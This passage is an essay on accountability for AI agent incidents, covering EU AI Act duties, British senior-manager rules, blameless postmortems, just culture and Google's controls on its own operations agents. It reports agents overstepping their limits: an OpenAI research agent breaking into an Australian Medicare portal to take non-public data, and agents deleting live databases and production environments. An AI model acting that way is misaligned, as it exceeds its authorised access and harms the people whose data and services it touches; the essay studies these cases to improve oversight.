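Liability law decides who pays after the damage. The EU's AI Act instead tells companies what to do beforehand, and several of its rules read like a response to the problems in the booking company's postmortem. It calls the company that supplies a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. These are its main rules on records, oversight and incidents:

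| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its life. |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months. |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the provider's instructions. Give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. |
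| 73 | Provider | Report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days, or sooner in the gravest cases. |

Article 26 would have helped the colleague who approved the agent's list, because it requires a deployer to give its overseers real authority and training. A company that asked someone to approve an agent's actions without either would itself be breaking the law. Article 14 mentions automation bias, but telling people about it may not help much, given how many of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command.

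All of this applies only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary coding or operations agent is not one. The Act puts two groups of AI systems in that category. The first is AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The second is AI for uses listed in an annex. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives examples of these uses, including recruitment, credit checks, insurance pricing, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that deletes old databases for a booking company does none of these things. The Act classifies systems by their intended use, so the loss of the clinics' calendars, though serious for the clinics, doesn't make the agent high-risk.

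An operations agent could qualify as high-risk if a company used it as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, for example to keep a power grid within safe limits. The Act also covers critical digital infrastructure, but an agent that writes code or cleans up storage for a cloud company would not usually count as a safety component. If a company gave a general-purpose agent a high-risk job that the vendor had never intended, the company would take on the provider's duties.

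Managers might be more likely to encounter the AI Act's high-risk rules when they use AI to evaluate the people who supervise the agents. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists employee monitoring, performance evaluation and task allocation among the high-risk uses. A tool that scored engineers on how quickly they handled approval requests could fall under the Act even if the agent making the requests did not.

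Even for high-risk systems, these duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days before that date an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Strictly, the postponement covers the part of the Act that contains Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26. Article 73 is in a later chapter, but it has little to apply to in the meantime because the EU also postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Systems already on the market when the new dates arrive will mostly be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design.

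One duty in the Act does apply to a company that uses an ordinary agent. The company must take measures to support AI literacy among its staff, which might mean training them for their roles. Before the Omnibus softened this duty, the company had to make sure that its staff were sufficiently AI-literate.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an older law, would have mattered more to the booking company on the afternoon of the deletion. Under it, accidentally destroying personal data counts as a data breach, whether a person or an agent does it. If the clinics were in Europe, the company would have had to tell them without undue delay. The clinics would then have had 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the loss was unlikely to put patients at risk.

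### Naming a senior manager in advance

Unlike these laws, British financial regulation specifies which person inside the company has to answer. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019, regulators must approve the people who hold a firm's most senior posts. Each has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person is in charge of. At larger firms, one of the posts covers internal operations and technology.

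If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can look up who was responsible for that part of the business. It can then penalise that manager if it proves that she did not take the steps someone in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. As first passed, the law required the manager to prove that she had taken those steps, but Parliament removed that requirement in 2016.

The best-known example involving technology is the bank TSB. In April 2018 it moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had failed to take reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised the supplier that built and ran the system, including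 getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

Under a similar rule for agents, a regulator would start with the manager at the booking company who let the agents use engineers' accounts. His statement might say he was responsible for every agent with access to production. After the deletion, the regulator would ask what he had known about that access, whether he had tested the vendor's safeguards, and whether he had given the approvers enough information to do their job. It would not need to know the agent's reasoning at 14:12, and it would have no reason to begin with the last person to click a button. Because the company would have named him beforehand, he would also have a strong reason to ask those questions before anything went wrong.

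The regime has weaknesses that would carry over. The regulator has to prove its case, and it took five years to fine Abarca. Nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable steps for an agent whose behaviour may change with the next model. A manager might protect himself by demanding more sign-offs from the engineers below him, which would leave them with the same fifty approval requests and more paperwork. Conduct rules also require most ordinary staff at financial firms to act with due skill, care and diligence. Finally, the regime relies on a regulator that already licenses and inspects the firm, and a company that manages dentists' calendars has no such regulator.

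### The model developer in front of a parliament

The developer of the underlying model is usually furthest from the damage. The booking company has no contract with the developer unless the developer also sells the agent. Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, among other duties, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These include deaths and serious harm to property, but probably not a company's lost appointments.

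OpenAI was much more directly involved in the Australian incident, because it had built the model and was also running the agent. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

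OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of past training and testing. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a public address for reporting security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent, so the government was responsible for part of the delay, but OpenAI was responsible for most of it.

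The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public in late September and said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). On 6 October, a parliamentary committee already studying AI questioned the company in Sydney. Sam Altman, its chief executive, declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. "I want to begin with an apology," Kwon told the committee, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

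The hearing met most of the requirements in Bovens's definition of accountability. Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" before contacting anyone, and accepted that this was a mistake. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email, an admission that an internal review would probably not have produced. By then, the company had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents.

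Kwon spoke for the company and blamed neither the agent nor an employee. Having one person answer for the whole organization is the simplest of the four ways Bovens describes of dealing with the problem of many hands. It gave Australians someone to question, but they still didn't learn who at OpenAI had decided to hold back the news for a month.

The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. That may well be the reason, since Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. The agent can't have a guilty mind in law, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI had one.

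On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had commissioned from its own agencies, but it did not publish the review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that Australia will require AI companies to report when their models go rogue. However, the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) was only to "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. Ministers said they also wanted a new regulator able to impose significant penalties, but they don't plan to put the legislation to parliament until 2027. OpenAI had told the committee in October that it would welcome a duty to report.

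The review also suggested a new offence of "failure to prevent", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A company would commit the offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would no longer have to find a person who intended the break-in. They would have to show what the company could reasonably have done, much as British regulators do with a senior manager, and they would need its internal records to do so. As described, the offence would apply to developers such as OpenAI, but not to a booking company that had merely given somebody else's agent too much access.

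## Can a review avoid blame and still hold someone accountable?

Much of the evidence for an offence like the one Australia is considering would come from what a company's employees told one another. Companies that hold blameless postmortems forgo punishment so that employees will share as much of this information as possible. Critics think these companies give up too much by not punishing people.

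### Trading punishment for detail

John Allspaw's essay for Etsy (2013) describes a cycle in which managers punish or retrain an engineer who contributed to an outage. Her colleagues then trust managers less and keep details to themselves. As a result, managers know less about how people really work, and engineers hear less about weaknesses that haven't yet caused trouble, so the next outage becomes more likely.

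Suppose the approver at the booking company usually approved lists without opening the databases, because he got several a day. This may be the most useful fact in the review, since it means the approval step was protecting very little, but it is also the fact most likely to get him disciplined. If he keeps quiet, the company may conclude that he made an isolated mistake and leave the step as it was.

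Allspaw argues that a person's action must have made sense to them at the time, or they would not have taken it. Google's workbook favors leaving out names because people who fear public shame avoid risks and may cover up facts that reviewers need. It also advises reviewers to look for the source of any misleading information.

The engineer still has responsibilities. Allspaw writes that engineers are "very much on the hook" for making the company safer, and that they should help design the repairs because they know their own mistake best. In *Just culture* (2008), Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher whose work Allspaw draws on, distinguishes two kinds of accountability. Backward-looking accountability means blaming and punishing someone, while forward-looking accountability means working out what to change and who has to change it. He thinks blame can make people less accountable, because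 they give fewer accounts of what they did.

A blameless review seems to conflict with Bovens's definition, in which an actor must be able to face consequences, but it can attach those consequences to what people do after the incident. The engineer doesn't lose her job over the deletion, though she could lose it for lying to the reviewers or ignoring a repair she had agreed to make. If the company never checks whether repairs are made, critics are right to say that nobody is accountable.

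### Do people report more when they are protected?

The best-known evidence comes from aviation. In 1997 Denmark's freedom-of-information law forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports it had received. In 1998 it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors. In 2001 parliament made reporting compulsory, banned the authority from disclosing reports, and ruled out prosecuting people for what they reported. According to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), reports of problems in flight had risen by more than 75% after two years, and the authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002.

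The Danish law both protected people who reported and made it illegal not to report, so the figures can't show how much of the rise came from protection, though people often cite them as proof that it works. Reporting may also have been unusually low before the law changed. If it was still at half its 1996 level then, a 75% rise would have brought it back to only about 88% of that level.

A Dutch case separates the effect of fear from other causes a little better. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when the pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three air traffic controllers to court. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Controllers' incident reports then fell by 50%, as Moxon reported for the aviation news site FlightGlobal. Prosecution was apparently enough to discourage reporting,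 even without a penalty. But the figure is only a before-and-after comparison, and it comes from aviation officials who wanted better protection.

People may also stop machines from recording them. Dekker describes how investigators of a 1995 crash in New Zealand gave the cockpit voice recorder to prosecutors for a manslaughter case. Pilots sued to stop the police using it and lost, and some soon began disabling the recorders on their flights. An engineer who thinks her manager will use an agent's session log against her could keep her work out of that log by running the agent from a personal account.

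The American scheme keeps reports away from the regulator that can punish pilots, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA funds the scheme, but NASA has received the reports since 1976. The pilots' union had insisted that the FAA not receive them, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The protection for pilots who report has limits, which Dyer sets out in *Aviation Safety and Reporting System ASRS in Jeopardy*. A pilot must report within ten days, and the act must have been neither deliberate nor criminal. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no penalty. A pilot can use this immunity only once in five years.

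Hospital research is thinner than one might expect after decades of campaigns against blame. *Awareness of reporting practices and barriers to incident reporting among nurses* surveyed 308 Jordanian nurses and found that the main barriers to reporting incidents were worry about discipline, fear of blame, and forgetting. But a 2026 review, *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, covered 44 studies of how hospitals respond to incidents and found none that tracked actual reporting rates over time as a main outcome.

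Training or a new reporting tool can also lead people to report more. In *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety*, trainee doctors at one hospital took a course, and their reports rose from 19 to 44 between two eight-month periods. Trainees in a comparison group reported no change. An emergency department built its own reporting tool, and its doctors' reports rose from 81 in 2009 to 561 in 2012, according to *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors*. Fear is therefore only one of several things that stop people from reporting, and a company that promises not to punish anyone but provides a tedious form may receive few reports.

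None of these studies took place in a software company, where outages are hard to hide. The clinics would have called the booking company whether or not its engineers felt safe. Protection should matter more for near misses, such as an engineer who cancels a deletion at the last second and tells nobody, and for facts that only one person knows, such as whether the approver had read the list. A company's promise is also weaker than Denmark's law, because it can bind the company's managers but a court may still order the company to produce the postmortem. People also stay silent for reasons that have little to do with punishment. In *Drawing the Line*, the psychologist Patrick Hudson includes the fear of looking unprofessional and the fear of bringing news that people in authority don't want to hear. An engineer who doubts that an expensive new agent is safe could have both fears.

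### Three objections

One objection is that blamelessness protects negligent people along with honest ones. Allspaw's principle that an action made sense at the time doesn't distinguish between them, because reckless acts also make sense to the people who commit them, such as an engineer who switches off the backups so that he can leave early. After mechanics' mistakes led to the 1996 ValuJet crash, which killed 110 people, the editor of an aviation magazine argued that workers need some fear of prosecution. Dekker replies that such threats deter people from reporting errors, not from making them. The Danish and Dutch figures support only the claim about reporting, since they count reports and not errors. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment, people who had to answer for their accuracy checked the machine more carefully, though nobody threatened them with prosecution.

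A review without names can also hide managers' decisions. "The access policy was too permissive" leaves out that somebody wrote the policy and that somebody else may have warned against it. Google's workbook gives the example of an executive who says that someone must have known beforehand that a change was a bad idea, and asks why nobody listened to that person. It treats the remark as blameful and suggests asking instead whether there were warning signs and why people might have dismissed them. That question is kinder to a junior engineer, but the executive had a point, because a general answer about warning signs may leave out that an engineer objected and a manager overruled her. Reviewers can avoid this by describing decisions by role, as in "the head of infrastructure received this warning in May and decided to go ahead".

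The people harmed may also get no answer. Dekker admits that stronger protection for reports can keep information from patients and their families, who may not want to punish anyone. Denmark's authority publishes an anonymous annual summary, which might tell a passenger little about her own flight. The booking company could keep its employees' statements confidential and still tell the clinics what happened, what data they had lost and which executive would answer their questions. The clinics don't need the approver's name for any of this, though they might reasonably want to know whether the company has dealt with anyone who was reckless.

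### Just culture and the substitution test

Companies usually answer the first objection with a policy called just culture, which protects people who make honest mistakes but not those who are reckless or commit sabotage. In 1997 the psychologist James Reason published an influential version, a series of questions about the person who acted, such as whether she intended the harm or knowingly broke a safe procedure. He also included the substitution test, which he credited to Neil Johnston. Reviewers ask whether someone with similar training and experience would have acted differently, given what was known at the time. If the answer is probably no, there is little point in blaming her.

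Reviewers who know the outcome will tend to imagine a more careful substitute than they would really find, so the booking company could run the test for real. During an ordinary workday, it could send ten engineers a made-up list of eleven databases, one of them live but with a misleading name. In Anthropic's experiment, about 86% of testers approved a dangerous command. If the engineers approved the list at the same rate, eight or nine of the ten would do so, and the original approver would pass the test.

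That result would clear him and show that the approval step was at fault. It also shows the test's main weakness: it compares people with their colleagues, not with a standard of what is safe. If a whole team has become careless, every member passes. RaDonda Vaught would probably have passed for overriding the drug cabinet, if nurses at her hospital did so every day as she said. It is much less clear whether she would have passed for missing the warning on the vial. Reviewers need to apply the test to each decision separately, and if everyone would have done the same, they should ask who allowed it to become normal.

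### Who decides what counts as reckless?

Dekker thinks advice on just culture puts too much effort into describing the line between honest and culpable mistakes. No description settles a case, because answering each of Reason's questions takes another judgement. Experienced workers knowingly depart from written procedures all the time because the procedures never quite fit the job, and calling this a "violation" assumes that the rule was right.

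Dekker gives the example of a surgeon in New Zealand whom prosecutors charged with manslaughter after three patients died. The deaths could also be evidence that New Zealand vetted foreign surgeons poorly, or that the hospital was badly run, since the surgeon testified that he had only medical students to help him operate. Each explanation would lead to different fixes, while a conviction leads to hardly any. Dekker therefore cares more about who decides which conduct is culpable than about where they draw the line.

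Dekker prefers to have conduct judged by people who understand the work and don't manage the person concerned. He recommends that a separate safety department handle incidents with help from the person's peers. Etsy also relied on engineers to tell managers what counted as appropriate behaviour. At the booking company, the obvious judge would be the manager who let agents use engineers' accounts, and blaming the engineer would make him look better. Dekker sees the same conflict of interest in countries where prosecutors work inside the aviation regulator, which may have supervised an airline badly.

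Peers have interests too, and may forgive a colleague for things they would want to be forgiven for themselves. Dekker's argument that no act is culpable in itself also goes further than most companies need. Few reviewers would hesitate to blame an engineer who deleted a database in revenge. His theory is more useful in the common, doubtful cases, where the choice of judge can decide the result. In an interview with AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, Dekker noted that American organisations tend to treat just culture as a way to hold employees accountable. Employees who know this may be no more willing to talk than before.

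He also asks organisations to say in advance which decisions they leave to individuals. If a company gives people too little authority and then holds them accountable for the result, it "shrinks the discretionary space before action" and enlarges it after something goes wrong. The booking company's approver was in that position. Nobody had told him he could hold up a list while he investigated, but everyone at the review might assume he could have.

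### When one of the actors is an agent

NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* starts from the idea that the best way to learn why people did something is to ask them and protect them from the consequences of answering. Neither step works well with an agent. It may give a reason that had nothing to do with its action, and it has no career to protect, so promising not to punish it achieves nothing. The engineer and the approver still need that promise, because they know things the agent's log can't show.

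Reviewers can apply the substitution test more literally to an agent than to a person. They can give other models the same instructions, files and permissions, and run each one many times. If most models delete "bookings-old", the problem is probably in what the company gave them. If only one does, the company should raise it with the vendor. The test clears a person who passes it of blame, but for an agent it only helps engineers decide what to repair.

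It is also easy to blame an agent, because nobody's feelings or career suffer. A review that is careful not to blame any human may therefore settle on "AI error", which upsets no one and leaves the engineer's account with the same power to delete production data. How the reviewers describe the agent affects which repairs they think of:

| The agent as | What the booking company might write | Likely repair | What it may miss |
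|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | An engineer ran an agent from an account that could delete production data. | Narrower access | Why the agent picked a live database |
| A component that failed | This version of the agent marked a live database as disused in 6 of 20 test runs. | A fix from the vendor, and a block on deletions until then | What information would have prevented the mistake |
| A participant | The agent wrote that the name suggested an old copy. It had not checked when anyone last used the database. | A last-used date beside each name | Influences that the agent never wrote down |

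Trent (2026), in *Don't Blame the Bot*, argues for treating the agent as a tool. People choose its goal, the systems it can touch and the identity it uses, he writes, so "the bot did it" explains nothing. This view fits the law and directs reviewers to things people can change. But Trent's list of human failures goes well beyond "user error" to include vague goals, approval steps that are only for show, and cases in which "nobody owned the outcome". He also admits that people don't give an agent its method, and compares the agent to an unpredictable intern with access to production. That comparison suggests that reviewers should also examine the agent's reasoning, as they would an intern's.

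Treating the agent as a component encourages measurement and involves the vendor. But engineers say a component has failed when it doesn't meet its specification, and an agent has no specification that covers every database it might work on.

*The Postmortem Template With No Row for the Model's Inference*, an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, argues for recording the agent's inference. The engineer recalls an outage in which an agent read the instructions for a stuck queue, decided that the symptoms matched a different problem, and ran the wrong recovery script. The postmortem's author found no place for this in the template and wrote under "root cause" that the instructions were incorrect, although they were fine. The team then resolved to improve the wording, which would not have helped.

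The post proposes four new fields: what the agent inferred, what it should have inferred, which signal it missed, and what change to its information or tools would have led it to the right answer. It also replaces the category "AI failure" with four others: bad reasoning from good information, wrong results from a tool, out-of-date data, and a faulty handover between agent and human. The loss of "bookings-old" would probably fall under the last two, since the agent worked from an old name and the approver saw only that name.

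The template is only partly at fault, because the author could have written under contributing factors that the agent misread the symptoms. But people in a hurry fill in the boxes in front of them, so a box for the inference would probably help. In the post's template, this field states what the agent "believed", copied word for word from its trace. Since traces can leave out what mattered, "the agent wrote" would be more accurate. The fourth field is a prediction, so somebody should test it by running the job again with the change in place. The post proposes closing one kind of repair after the agent passes a test based on the incident, but a single pass proves little if the mistake is rare. The post rests on one engineer's experience, and nobody has compared the new template with an old one.

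### Google's rules for its own agents

Google, whose template the post criticises, now runs agents that respond to faults in its own production systems. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) sets out the company's rules for them. An agent may not use its developers' standing credentials. It has its own identity, under which Google permanently records its actions, and it gets access only when it needs it. The agent must also log the signals it used, the explanations it considered, why it chose an action and how confident it was. The blog post recommends including much the same information in a postmortem, but Google collects it before anything goes wrong.

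The agents don't carry out changes directly. A separate control system first does a dry run, which predicts the effects of an action without performing it, and then checks, for example, whether the action relates to an open incident. An agent may act without approval on minor incidents, but if the risk looks high, the control system sends the request to an engineer. Engineers can also stop all the agents at once. Google wants the underlying tools to be unable to bring down production by themselves, whoever is using them. Under rules like these, the booking company's agent would have needed a dry run before deleting "bookings-old", and that might have shown the clinics' live connections.

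When one of these agents, AI Operator, got the cause of an incident wrong, another AI model wrote a critique of its reasoning and filed a bug report with a plan for improving it. This is close to a postmortem of the agent's reasoning, although the reviewing model might miss the same errors. Google's engineers can also have an AI assistant file the repairs from a postmortem as bugs and assign them to "the relevant engineers". This saves typing, but the assistant could assign a repair to someone who lacks the authority or time to do it.

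### A named owner for every agent

Google's rules let reviewers trace an action to a particular agent, but a person still has to answer for that action. One proposal is for companies to name a human owner for every agent before it starts work, much as British financial firms name a senior manager for each part of the business. The owner would decide what the agent can access and when it must ask for approval, and would answer for its actions in a review.

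The argument for naming an owner is that unassigned duties tend to go undone. Google's workbook criticises a postmortem for having four owners and recommends having just one, because "declaring official ownership results in accountability, which leads to action". At the booking company, an owner would have had to find out whether the approvers were catching mistakes and whether the accounts were safe. The clinics and the chief executive would also have known whom to ask, and nobody would have had to pick a culprit on the day of the accident.

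The objection to naming an owner in advance is that the company may simply be choosing its scapegoat early. Suppose an engineer is named as an agent's owner and asks for a separate account for it, but her manager refuses because it would take a week to set up. The postmortem calls her "the owner", and people who don't know about the refusal will assume that she chose the agent's access. A company might also give one engineer forty agents, more than she could supervise, or use her name to draw attention away from a vendor's badly designed product.

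Both arguments assume that the owner can cut the agent's access and switch it off. If she can do so without asking anyone, she can fairly answer for what it has access to and whether it stays on. If she has to ask permission, the company should record each request and who refused it, so that responsibility for the risk moves to that person. Under this rule, the engineer's manager would answer for the missing account. The owner also shouldn't have to answer for everything the agent does. She could explain why it had access to production, but only the model's developer can investigate why the model tends to delete things.

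### Rewriting "user error: misconfigured role"

The table below rewrites Amazon's explanation of its December 2025 outage as contributing factors. It is an illustration, not Amazon's postmortem, and the owners' titles are invented. The second column separates what Amazon or the press has reported from what is assumed here.

| Contributing factor | Basis | Owner with the power to change it | Repair, and how to check it |
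|---|---|---|---|
| The role could delete a live environment. | Follows from Amazon's statement | Head of access management | Remove that right. Confirm that the system refuses a test deletion. |
| Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it. | Press reports | Head of internal AI tools | Give Kiro its own identity and fewer rights. Confirm that the log names it. |
| The change needed no second approval. | Press reports | Executive in charge of production changes | Require one for destructive actions. Sample a month of changes. |
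| Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment. | Press reports | Kiro's product manager | Repeat the task many times in a copy. Publish how often it deletes, before and after a fix. |
| Kiro's request, if it made one, did not show what would be lost. | Assumed | Designer of Kiro's approval screen | Show the result of a dry run. Test whether engineers then refuse harmful requests. |
| Leaders wanted 80% of staff to use Kiro every week. | Press reports | Executive who set the target | Exclude production work from the target. Tell staff in writing. |

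AWS did act on the third factor, by requiring peer review for production access. "User error" leaves out the fourth altogether.

The engineer isn't responsible for any of these repairs, because an ordinary engineer probably couldn't carry them out. The engineer would still have to tell the reviewers what Kiro proposed, what the screen showed and what seemed likely to happen. If the engineer had knowingly switched off a compulsory safeguard, people outside that chain of command would use the substitution test to decide whether doing so was reckless. The reviewers would leave that decision to them, so that the next engineer still has a reason to talk.

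The rewritten version names no culprit, but it requires more of managers than Amazon's explanation does. Each owner would need a deadline, and one person would have to check all six repairs, because six owners can easily wait for one another. An owner who missed her deadline would have to explain why, and the company could hold her accountable for the delay even though it had punished nobody for the outage.
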